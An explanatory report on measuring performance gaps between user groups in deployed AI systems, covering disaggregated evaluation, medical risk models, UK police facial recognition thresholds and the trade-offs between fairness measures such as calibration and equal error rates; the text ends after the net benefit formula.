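# Detecting performance gaps between user groups in deployed AI systems with data from several organisations

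## What a performance gap between groups is

A performance gap is a difference in how well an AI system works for two groups, or for one group and everyone else, on a stated measure such as accuracy. For example, a speech recogniser may transcribe one accent much less accurately than another, or a model that warns of a disease may miss a larger share of cases in women than in men. A group can be any set of people or cases that share a characteristic. The characteristic is often already recorded, as with age, sex or the make of scanner used, but analysts may also discover it in the data. To find a gap, evaluators score the system for each group separately as well as for everyone together, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation.

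Each group needs a separate score because an overall average can hide poor performance for a small group. Suppose a system makes predictions about 1,000 people, and is right about 95% of the 900 people in the larger group and 70% of the 100 in the smaller one. Its overall accuracy is the average weighted by group size, 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%, or 92.5%. That figure doesn't show that the system was wrong about three in ten people in the smaller group. If accuracy for the smaller group dropped to 50%, overall accuracy would fall by only two points, to 90.5%. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. With 90 people in one group and 10 in the other, a system that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second still scores 90%.

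### Who holds which data

The developer is the organisation that builds the system and tests it before release. A deployer is an organisation that uses it on real people, such as a hospital, an employer or a police force. European law makes a similar distinction between "providers" and "deployers". Raman, Shen and colleagues use the same distinction in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, and point out that a deployer who modifies a system heavily enough may count as both a provider and a deployer.

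The developer and the deployer have very different information. The developer has the test data it gathered before release and knows the system's components, its intended uses and the measures its engineers already track. It usually doesn't learn what later happened to the people on whom a customer used the system, but the deployer does. A hospital, for example, knows which patients the system flagged and, in time, which of them were really ill, and its records may also give their age, sex or ethnicity. However, it has this information only for its own patients, and it seldom knows much about how the system works.

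An auditor is anyone who tries to measure the gap, whether from inside either organisation or from outside both. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed parties and responsibilities. Outside auditors may be more credible when the results are embarrassing. In most cases, though, they can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs, and with some systems they can't see the outputs either.

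### Counting errors group by group

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, missed cases and false alarms, which are rarely equally harmful. To separate them, evaluators compare the system's predictions with what turned out to be true. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) does this for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Whether each tumour was malignant is the reference label, the outcome that evaluators treat as the truth when they score the system. Since ADNEX produces a probability, someone must also choose an operating threshold, the score above which its output counts as positive. At a threshold of 10%, the women fall into four cells.

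| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) |

The first column gives the sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that the system flags (414 of 434, or 95%). The second gives the specificity, which is the share of people without the condition that the system does not flag (296 of 460, or 64%). Prevalence is the share of all the women who have the condition (434 of 894, or 49%), and it does not depend on the model.

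The threshold reflects a judgement about how many needless advanced operations are acceptable for each one on a woman with cancer. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries thought thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. A higher threshold flags fewer women with benign tumours but misses more with malignant ones, so two hospitals can run the same model on similar patients and get different sensitivities only because they set the threshold differently.

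To describe a gap between groups, one needs a table like this for each group. For example, if 20% of each group has the condition, the invented system from the beginning could be right about 70% of the smaller group in more than one way.

| | Larger group (900) | Smaller group (100), system misses half the true cases | Smaller group (100), system misses few true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 162 | 10 | 19 |
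| False negatives | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| False positives | 27 | 20 | 29 |
| True negatives | 693 | 60 | 51 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Specificity | 96% | 75% | 64% |

The accuracy gap is 25 points in both cases. In the middle column, the system misses half the sick people in the smaller group. In the last column, it finds nearly all of them, a higher share than in the larger group, but it also raises more false alarms. Someone who looked only at sensitivity would conclude from the last column that the system serves the smaller group better. Measures of a gap can conflict, so anyone reporting a gap has to say which measure they mean.

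Accuracy also changes with prevalence. If ADNEX keeps the same sensitivity and specificity in a group in which only 10% of tumours are malignant, its accuracy drops from 79% to 67%, although women with malignant tumours and women with benign ones each have the same chance of a correct result as before. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) gives a real example from a system that detects enlarged hearts. Its accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups in which the share of enlarged hearts ranged from 0.08 to 0.61. Prevalence probably explains some of that spread, but not all of it, since sensitivity also differed significantly in 6 of 17 groups.

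Two other measures use the scores directly, without a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition receives a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking; ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 20% risk by a well-calibrated model, about 20% have the condition.

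A model can rank patients well but give inaccurate probabilities, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but anyone following the model would now advise against advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer. The real ADNEX had a mild form of this problem. It ranked the women well, but 23% more of them had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. If a model underestimates risk like this in only one group, a shared threshold will miss more of that group's cases than it should, and comparing AUROCs won't reveal the problem.

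### How the practice developed

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires researchers to report clinical trial results separately by race, gender and age. In computing, researchers had compared face recognition systems across groups since the early 2000s, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made disaggregated evaluation widely known. It tested commercial products that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing set of test photographs and 86% of another, so they built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

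In the spring of 2017 they ran products from Microsoft, the Chinese company Face++ and IBM on these portraits. Overall accuracy was 93.7% for Microsoft, 90.0% for Face++ and 87.9% for IBM. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, in the same order, while no product got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but at least 61% of each product's errors.

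Image quality is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, but Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked only at the South African portraits, which were of good and consistent quality. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women in that set and nobody else, though only 91 of the 437 portraits showed lighter-skinned people. This result doesn't show that skin tone is the whole cause, either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin tone may go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

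According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the study had led all three companies to address the gaps. But it was a laboratory test in which the auditors chose the photographs and used no customer data, and the companies had set the thresholds, so it did not show how well the products worked on the faces customers submitted.

Companies can also look for gaps themselves before release. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, through interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Many teams had trouble with the first step, choosing a measure. One team that built text prediction normally tracked how often users accepted a suggestion, but a member objected that "usage is not a success metric". A fraud detection team's customer, a money-transfer business, decided what counted as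 good performance, and the people whose transfers the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion.

Teams also had difficulty choosing the groups. Most had no regular contact with the people their system might work poorly for, so they relied on their own experience or chose whichever groups looked easy to help. One practitioner mentioned speakers of British English, for whom a fix had been quick, though technology neglects other groups more. Privacy rules kept teams from collecting the demographic details that a disaggregated evaluation requires. Several considered asking colleagues to volunteer theirs, but that would have produced a test set of people much like the builders. Managers also wanted evidence of a gap before they would pay for the evaluation that could provide it.

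Six of the seven teams that took part in the workshops made language products, and all of them had volunteered, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common these obstacles are, though good evidence that they exist. The results of a later and much larger survey are consistent with the interviews. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded from 0 to 3 how fully evaluators report on bias, unequal performance, privacy and other social effects of general-purpose models. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Selection probably accounts for some of the difference, because the outside studies were found by searching for work on these subjects, while developers' release reports were included whatever they covered. The grades also measure how detailed the reporting is, not how sound it is. Even so, companies often don't report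 enough to show whether their models work equally well for everyone.

### Unequal performance, unequal treatment and offensive output

People use the word "bias" for several different things, including unequal treatment and performance gaps. Unequal treatment means that a system applies a different rule to someone because of the group they belong to. A performance gap can exist without it. A speech recogniser can put every recording through the same steps and still make far more mistakes with Black speakers than with white ones, as researchers found for five commercial products that Barocas and colleagues discuss. A system can also treat groups differently to avoid a gap. For example, a medical model might use separate thresholds for men and women so that it catches the same share of cases in both.

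Offensive content is also distinct from a performance gap. A chatbot can answer everyone's questions equally well and still do harm by repeating a slur or a stereotype, and a polite chatbot may understand some dialects badly. Reuel and colleagues accordingly grade unequal performance separately from stereotyping and sensitive content. The measures above capture only unequal performance.

A performance gap is a reason to look for a cause, but it does not prove that anyone built the system badly, because there are many possible causes. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will generally not perform equally well for all of them, because the data differ from group to group and some predictions are harder than others.

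### Why one organisation's data may not be enough

The first step is to find the gap, which is hard when the data are scattered across organisations. A hospital might run a risk model on 1,000 patients a year, 20 of whom belong to a particular minority. If a tenth of those 20 have the condition, the hospital has only two true cases from which to estimate the model's sensitivity for the group. The estimate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A low estimate may be due to chance, and a high one is only weak evidence that the model detects the condition reliably in that group.

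The developer may have sold the model to fifty such hospitals, but it doesn't see which patients fell ill. Together the hospitals have about 100 true cases from the group. If the model missed 40 of those, but only one in ten cases among everyone else, the gap would be clear in the pooled data, meaning the records or summary counts from several sites that an auditor analyses together. (A site is one deployer, or one of its locations, that contributes data.) Neither the developer nor any single hospital could have seen the gap. Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose whom they supply, and an auditor would need that information to know which hospitals to ask. The hospitals would then have to agree on what counts as a case and who belongs to the group, and find a way to combine their figures without revealing private information about their patients.

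## Why a system that passed its developer's tests fails for some users

A developer tests a system on particular people, with particular inputs and settings, and often one part at a time. A system that does well in these tests may do worse if a customer's conditions differ, and the drop in performance may mostly affect one group. The tests can also miss a gap that already exists, because they measure something other than the errors that later cause harm.

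### Patients from places that developers didn't study

A model is likely to make more errors on members of a group if few of them appear in its training data. If few appear in the test data, the developer doesn't notice those errors. The two problems tend to occur together because developers often collect one set of records and hold part of it back for testing. A hospital in another country may then be the first to use the model on patients unlike any in that set.

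In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) looked for this effect in medical AI that regulators had approved or clinics already used. They selected 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, from 296,499 articles published between 1998 and January 2024. Studies that also tested clinicians gave them the same cases as the AI.

| | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | P-value of the difference |
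|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as the model's development | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| Other countries or cities | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |

The AI did clearly better than the clinicians where its developers had built it. Elsewhere it did slightly worse, by a margin that chance could easily produce. Its average was almost nine points lower elsewhere, while the clinicians' average was only one point lower. These averages come from different studies of different diseases, so they don't show that any one model got worse when it was moved. But if the cases elsewhere had simply been harder, the clinicians should have done noticeably worse too.

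Almost half of the patient groups came from China and the United States, and no study came from a low-income country. In the roughly eight studies from lower-middle-income countries, the AI was right 76.7% of the time and clinicians 82.2%. For Black and multiracial patients, the AI was right 79.7% of the time and clinicians 79.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the AI may still do about as well as clinicians for patients whom research neglects. That is too hopeful for the poorer countries, since a real deficit of five points could easily fail to reach statistical significance with only eight studies. The racial comparison is also weak, because the reviewers inferred race from the country when a study didn't report it.

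### One threshold for everyone

The face search used by British police has a gap that a simple accuracy test would have missed. The software company Cognitec makes the algorithm. The Home Office, the interior ministry, is the "provider of the system" and police forces are its users, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person from a security camera, phone or doorbell. The software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody, gives each comparison a similarity score, and returns the best matches that score above a threshold. All forces use the system, and together they run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests. One chief constable sets the threshold for all of them, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament.

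The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested facial recognition software for the Home Office and describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Its staff reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of another product. The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. The staff searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the same volunteer, and the software ranked it first in 3,510 of them. A developer who measured only this would report 99.9% accuracy and no gap between groups.

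But police also search for people who aren't in the database, and any face the software returns is then the wrong one. The laboratory ran 3,914 such searches, and the table gives the share that returned at least one wrong face. Its first column of figures gives the sensitivity, here the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

| Group | Sensitivity at threshold 0.90 | False matches at 0.85 | False matches at 0.80 | False matches at 0.75 |
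|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Everyone | 91.9% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% |

The software applies the same rule to every face, but photographs of two different Black women reach a high score more often than photographs of two different white women. More of the Black women's pairs therefore pass any threshold low enough to let strangers through. A plausible reason is that the software was trained on fewer Black women's faces and so distinguishes them less finely, but the laboratory didn't investigate the cause.

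At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women. This ratio is imprecise because the laboratory ran only about 800 of these searches on white women, and their rate of 0.1% probably represents a single false match. The gap is still too large to be due to chance.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but it created a different gap. Matching photographs of Black men scored lower than those of other people, and the software now found the right person in only 83% of searches for Black men, against 99% for Asian men. At 0.85 both gaps were small. The software found the right person in 95.3% to 99.6% of searches across the six groups, and the laboratory couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the differences in false matches. The laboratory had seen a similar pattern in NeoFace, a rival product. Computer Weekly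 quotes its finding that false matches increased at lower thresholds and affected more Black people than Asian or white people.

A false match can harm the person wrongly matched in the database, who may become a suspect. To estimate who these people would be, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but, at a threshold of 0.70, would be 9% of the people the software wrongly placed at the top of its list. White men made up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the people wrongly placed there.

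These estimates still assume a database with equal numbers from each group, but the real one is far larger and less balanced. If it resembles the arrest figures, it holds about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database did, and more than 400 times as many of white men. Most false matches are between people of the same group, so white men probably face more of them in real searches than in the test. The real gap could therefore be narrower, even though false matches overall are probably more common.

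### What happened when police raised the threshold

The Home Office received draft findings of a possible bias in March 2024, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal police documents to describe what followed. Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. According to the documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias but left "results of limited benefit".

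If most of the earlier matches were correct, the fall is much larger than the laboratory's results would suggest. Even at 0.90, the strictest setting in the test, the software kept about 92% of the correct matches. If all of the 56% had been correct, and the software had performed as well on police photographs as on those in the test, about 51% of searches should still have returned someone.

One explanation is that many of the lost matches were wrong, so the police lost little. Another is that correct matches score much lower on grainy camera images than on the clear photographs in the test, so the higher threshold removed real leads. The published figures count possible matches without separating right from wrong, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is correct. To find out, a force would need to know what its investigators later learned about each candidate.

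The police and the Home Office declined to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office says that, at the threshold police use, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, the software found 97.4% of such people at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so police probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false matches is large. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports more recent figures from the police inspectorate. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

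A single force would have struggled to find this gap in its own searches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* gives totals for 2023–24 that range from 31,078 searches by London's Metropolitan Police to 1,727 by South Wales Police. If 1% of the South Wales searches were for Black women, in line with their share of arrests, the force would have run about 17 of them that year. Even the combined records of every force would be of limited use without the outcomes, because police often don't know whether the person in the image they are searching with is in the database.

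### Inputs that differ from the test data

The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart. Police often search with images from security cameras or doorbells, and the National Physical Laboratory warned that image quality can shift the scores, so a threshold may need adjusting for the images actually used. The police inspectorate later found officers submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account of the inspection, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

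The stored photographs can also be poor. In Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*, the Scottish watchdog says it has heard of custody images whose quality was too low. Because every force searches the same collection, one force's bad photographs weaken the other forces' searches.

Poor images create a gap between groups if one group's photographs are worse on average, or if the same blur reduces the software's accuracy more on some faces than on others. The test images were too good to show whether either was true.

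How people speak is often part of what defines a group, so speech input differs between groups. Software may transcribe one of two equally good recordings badly because it was trained on few speakers with that accent or dialect. The five commercial speech recognisers that made far more mistakes with Black speakers are an example. A developer who tests only on speakers like those in the training data would miss the problem, and a customer whose callers come from one region could see much worse results than another customer using the same product.

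Software versions differ too. The police were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, although the company had version 5.9 by 2025. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes clear improvement between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 entries in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which measures face recognition errors by group. In those tests, Cognitec made the most false matches on West African women aged 65 and over. In the British test, people over 41 had the lowest false match rate, 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80, but the laboratory didn't publish separate results for older Black women.

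Large gaps remain even in leading products. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the best system as of March 2025 made 358 times as many false matches on women over 65 from West Africa as on men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. As with the British ratio, a very low error rate in the better-served group can make the ratio very large, and the ratio alone doesn't show how often anyone is wrongly matched.

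The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, from Idemia. The second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found everyone it should have and returned no false matches in any group. So a shared threshold doesn't have to produce a gap if the scores for matching and non-matching faces are far enough apart in every group. But the laboratory used a similar set of photographs for this test, and an error-free result on clear images can't show which group would be affected first by errors on poor ones. The Home Office plans to test the algorithm in operation and monitor it in use.

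### The software and the officer who checks it

Under the official procedure, police don't arrest people on the software's output alone. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes a likely match to an investigator, who looks for other evidence. The Home Office relies on these checks to keep the algorithm's bias from affecting investigations. But the National Physical Laboratory explicitly excluded the officers' part from its test, so its results don't show how well the officers and the algorithm work together.

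Officers who review the software's matches may not catch its errors. The software searches millions of faces for those most like the probe, so a wrong candidate is likely to look similar and be hard to reject by eye. Human review may also reduce errors without closing the gap between groups. Suppose the software returns a stranger in 10% of searches for one group and 1% for another, and officers reject nine out of ten strangers in both. The rates fall to 1% and 0.1%, but the first group's rate is still ten times the second's. If officers are worse at telling apart faces from the first group, the ratio increases.

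Bot Mutiny describes what the inspectorate's report of November 2026 found about the checks in practice. Some investigators didn't know that the results were only intelligence, which they had to corroborate before acting. Others knew but made too few enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

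This is good evidence that the safeguard sometimes fails, but it doesn't give a failure rate for each group. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. That is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police don't log their use of the system, so people may become suspects without learning why.

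The medical studies also leave open how accurate clinicians are when they use the AI. Chen and colleagues compared AI with clinicians working on the same cases, but in many hospitals a clinician sees the AI's output and then decides. Together they could be more accurate than either alone, or less accurate if clinicians defer to the AI on the patients for whom it is least accurate.

### How little developers report about groups

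Customers could anticipate some of these failures if developers published results for each group, but few developers do so in any detail. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 release reports on their coverage of unequal performance. A score of 1 means a vague mention, 2 means concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 means enough detail to interpret the results. Cohere averaged 2.0, Google 1.3, OpenAI 1.2, Meta 0.75 and Anthropic 0.67, while AI21 Labs and Z.ai averaged 0. The average across all developers was about 0.7 in both 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025, so reporting wasn't improving.

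Ten people who worked for model developers gave some of the reasons in interviews. One said that a company runs such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that corporate customers worry about toxic output because it could embarrass them, but that unequal performance seems less of a threat to their reputation. Some developers may also run tests that they don't publish, which the grades can't reflect.

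Reports on medical AI have similar omissions. Chen and colleagues identified 510 studies of approved or deployed models but excluded 339 of them, about two thirds, because the information about patients or performance was incomplete. Only 83 of the remaining 171 gave the numbers of men and women. A hospital that wants to know how such a model performs on its older female patients will often find nothing published and must measure it itself.

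Even when someone has done the measurement, the result may not reach the people who need it. The public learned of the British findings on 4 December 2025, about 21 months after the Home Office saw the draft. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of them only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. On 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government promised a new law and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

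## Choosing the measure of a gap

A hospital that wants to know whether its model works equally well for every group has to choose among many measures. Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32 performance measures for medical prediction models. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the measures that researchers use to judge fairness between groups. The published version covers 63, according to Monnerat's *63 Ways to Measure Clinical AI Fairness*. Of these, 33 depend on a threshold that is often arbitrary, and only one focuses on clinical usefulness.

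### What each measure compares

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease that affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B. The model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both groups. It therefore flags 160 of the 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 healthy people in group A. In group B it flags 40 of the 50 ill people and 95 of the 950 healthy people. In the formulas below, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and n is the size of the group.

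| Measure | Formula | Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of ill people does the model flag? | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | What share of healthy people does it leave unflagged? | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of flagged people are ill? | 67% | 30% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | What share of everyone does it flag? | 24% | 13.5% |

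An auditor who compares sensitivity and specificity will report no gap, while one who compares positive predictive values will report a gap of 37 points. Both reports are correct. Sensitivity matters most to someone who is ill and needs the illness to be detected. Positive predictive value matters to someone the model has already flagged, who must decide whether to have a biopsy. In group B, 95 of the 135 flagged people are not ill, so a biopsy would be unnecessary for them.

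Some auditors reduce two gaps to one number. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, uses the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate (1 minus specificity). The invented system at the start had an accuracy of 70% in the smaller group. Its equalised odds difference is 40 points if it misses half of that group's true cases, and 32.5 points if it finds nearly all of them but raises many false alarms. The two numbers are similar, but the missed cases leave ill people untreated, while the false alarms send healthy people for tests.

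Selection rates require no reference label, so an employer can calculate them without knowing which rejected applicants would have done the job well. This helps explain why hiring rules use impact ratios. The impact ratio here is 13.5 / 24, or 0.56, even though the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups. Equalising the selection rates by flagging more of group B would mean flagging another 105 people, at least 95 of them healthy. A gap in selection rates is therefore weak evidence of a fault when prevalence really differs between the groups, but it is more worrying when there is no good reason to think prevalence differs.

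For calibration, *KAISEN* sorts each group's predictions into bins, for example 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculates the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of the group in the bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted risk|

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end, so *KAISEN* calculates it both with bins of equal width and with bins that hold equal numbers of people. It also reports the largest error in any bin, because an average can hide a large error in one bin. Neither figure shows the direction of the error. A model that understates everyone's risk by five points has the same ECE as one that overstates it by five, but only the first is likely to deny people treatment they need. An auditor should therefore also report the ratio of observed to predicted cases in each group.

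The gap in AUROC is the difference between the two groups' values. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses it as the main measure because it doesn't depend on a single threshold. This is useful before anyone has chosen a threshold, but once a system is in use, people experience its errors at a particular threshold. The British police's face search ranked the right person first almost every time, and its gaps appeared only when the laboratory applied thresholds.

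### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The positive predictive values in the example differ only because prevalence does:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For group A this is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 0.67. For group B it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.30.

Suppose the developer wants the model to show a probability instead of a flag. To be calibrated, the model must show 67% for flagged people in group A and 30% for those in group B. For unflagged people, the figures are about 5% and 1%. If the hospital treats everyone above 50%, it treats nobody in group B, and sensitivity there falls from 80% to zero. The hospital could restore equal error rates by using a lower threshold for group B, but it would then be applying a different rule to each group. Or the developer could have the model show 67% for flagged people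 in both groups, but that is more than double the true risk for those in group B.

The conflict is general. Let p be a group's prevalence, s₁ the average score of people with the condition and s₀ the average score of people without it. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group must equal the prevalence:

p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p, which rearranges to s₀ / (1 − s₁) = p / (1 − p)

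If the average score for ill people is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for healthy people, the left side is the same for both groups. But if prevalence differs between the groups, the right side differs too, so the scores can't be calibrated in both. The only exception is a perfect model, which gives every ill person a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0. In the example, calibrated scores for ill people average 54% in group A and 24% in group B.

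Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published this result in 2016, and Chouldechova published a related one about tools that predict reoffending in 2017. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, conclude that the right measure depends on the intended clinical use, and they choose calibration for their own work. The conflict between measures is small when prevalence is nearly equal across groups or the model is nearly perfect. Otherwise, an auditor who tries enough measures will find a gap in at least one, but can infer little from it about the model's quality.

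### Unequal performance from the best possible model

Equal prevalence doesn't guarantee equal performance either. Suppose a model's only input is a blood test. A clear result means a 10% or 90% risk of disease, and a borderline result means a 40% or 60% risk. The best possible model for this test gives each person the risk their result implies and flags those above 50%. It is right about 90% of people with clear results and 60% of people with borderline ones. If 80% of a larger group and 30% of a smaller group have clear results, its accuracy is 84% in the larger group and 69% in the smaller. This gap can arise even if half of each group has the disease and the model is perfectly calibrated in both.

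In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues considered several ways in which groups can differ and found that none guaranteed equal performance, even with large and representative data.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore propose a second, weighted comparison. The auditor picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as the test result, and estimates how likely someone with each value is to belong to the group. Those probabilities become weights, so that the whole population has the same mix of values as the group. The auditor then calculates:

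T = (performance in the group) − (weighted performance in the whole population)

In the blood test example, 30% of the whole population has clear results after weighting. The model's accuracy for this weighted population is 69%, the same as for the smaller group, so T is zero. The difference in test results explains the entire gap. If the model did worse for the smaller group than for other people with the same results, T would be negative.

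To choose which variable to match people on, the auditor needs some idea of why the groups differ. Matching on the model's inputs should remove the gap if people with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. Matching on the outcome should remove it if the disease looks the same in every group and only its prevalence differs, provided that the model doesn't use group membership. Matching on the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group.

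Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census data from California, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another whether a person had public health insurance. Matching on the inputs explained more of the gaps for income than for insurance, where the gaps generally remained. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group. Evidently, people with similar records had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group.

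However, a T of zero doesn't show that the developer couldn't have narrowed the gap. Suppose the developer had trained the blood test model on too few borderline cases, so that it was right about only 50% of them instead of 60%. Accuracy would be 82% in the larger group and 62% in the smaller. The weighted figure for the whole population would also be 62%, so T would still be zero, although a better model would have narrowed the gap by five points. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It is serious for an auditor because a developer is especially likely to have too little data on the kinds of cases that are common in a small group. To rule out this problem, someone has to check whether a better model is possible.

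### Gaps that harm people whoever caused them

Even when the model is as good as it can be, it is wrong about 31% of people in the smaller group and 16% in the larger. Explaining the gap doesn't help the people the model misdiagnoses. The hospital may also be able to reduce the gap, for example by ordering a second test for everyone with a borderline result. The model's developer wouldn't be at fault for the gap, but the hospital would be responsible for relying on a test that worked badly for some of its patients. An audit should therefore report the plain gap, which describes what happens to people, and use the weighted gap to look for causes.

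Pfohl and colleagues largely accept this. They write that fairness depends on how a model's use affects people, not just on the model, and that even accurate models can make disparities worse. For example, a model might correctly predict that patients from a poor district do badly after an operation, and lead surgeons to refuse them one that would still have helped.

Equalising the measure isn't always worthwhile. A hospital could close the 15-point gap by adding random errors to the larger group's results, which would help nobody. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* warns that attempts at fairness often worsen performance for the groups a model had served well. According to Monnerat, Matos and colleagues prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group, tied to patient outcomes.

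Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend and THIS Institute proposes calculating for each group, comes closer to measuring those outcomes. It counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how much harm each does:

Net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / n

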